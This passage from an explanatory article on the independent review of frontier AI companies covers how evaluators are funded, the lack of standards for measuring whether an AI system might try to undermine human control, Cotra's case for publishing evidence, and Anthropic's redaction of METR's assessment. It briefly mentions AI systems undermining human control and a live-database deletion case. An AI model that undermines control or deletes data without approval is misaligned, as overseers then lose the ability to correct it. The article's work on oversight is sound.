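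Only a law could fully remove that dependence, for instance by giving reviewers a right to the records or placing government evaluators inside companies, as one draft in Congress would. Reviewers' pay is easier to make independent of the company. Miles Brundage of AVERI, which also refuses cash from frontier companies but accepts free credits, has raised the possibility of an industry-wide fund, according to MINT Research. Anthropic aims to finish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

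### What reviewers can measure against

Even a fully independent reviewer needs something to compare the records with, such as the accounting standards that financial auditors use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, argues that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. According to Cotra, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly complained that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

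Cotra concludes that, for now, outside investigators should act more like scientists than auditors and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then learn which safeguards work, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly one.

Publishing the evidence is a good answer to the worry about social ties, because readers who can see it don't have to trust the person who collected it. But companies have to allow publication. Six weeks after the essay appeared, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. The removal had some justification, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same. But readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which is what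 Cotra wanted to avoid. The company that wants a redaction currently also decides whether it fits the agreed categories, so an independent body that could overrule unjustified redactions might help.

The lack of standards is a smaller problem for ordinary records than for frontier risks. A reviewer can determine whether a fraud warning about an address was false, or whether a retailer had approved the deletion of a live database, without new scientific methods. Such questions mostly require complete records and the freedom to choose which ones to read.
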